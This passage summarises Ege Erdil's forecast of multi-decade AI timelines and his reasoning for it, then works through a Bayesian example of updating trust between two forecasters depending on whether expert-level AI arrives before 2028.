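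Ege Erdil expects a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. He gave that date in "AI researchers debate what we should do next", a debate that Patel published on 27 November, along with about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil had given his reasons in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025). He argued that research depends on experiments and computing power as well as researchers, so automating the researchers speeds it up less than one might expect. He also argued that AI still lacked many abilities that people take for granted.

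Events will soon test part of this disagreement. Suppose a reader trusts two forecasters equally, and one gives a 50% chance that AI will beat experts at nearly everything before 2028 while the other gives 20%. If it happens, the reader should raise the weight on the first forecaster from 50% to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2), or about 71%. If it doesn't, the weight should fall to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.8), or about 38%, which would count against the earlier dates without refuting them.
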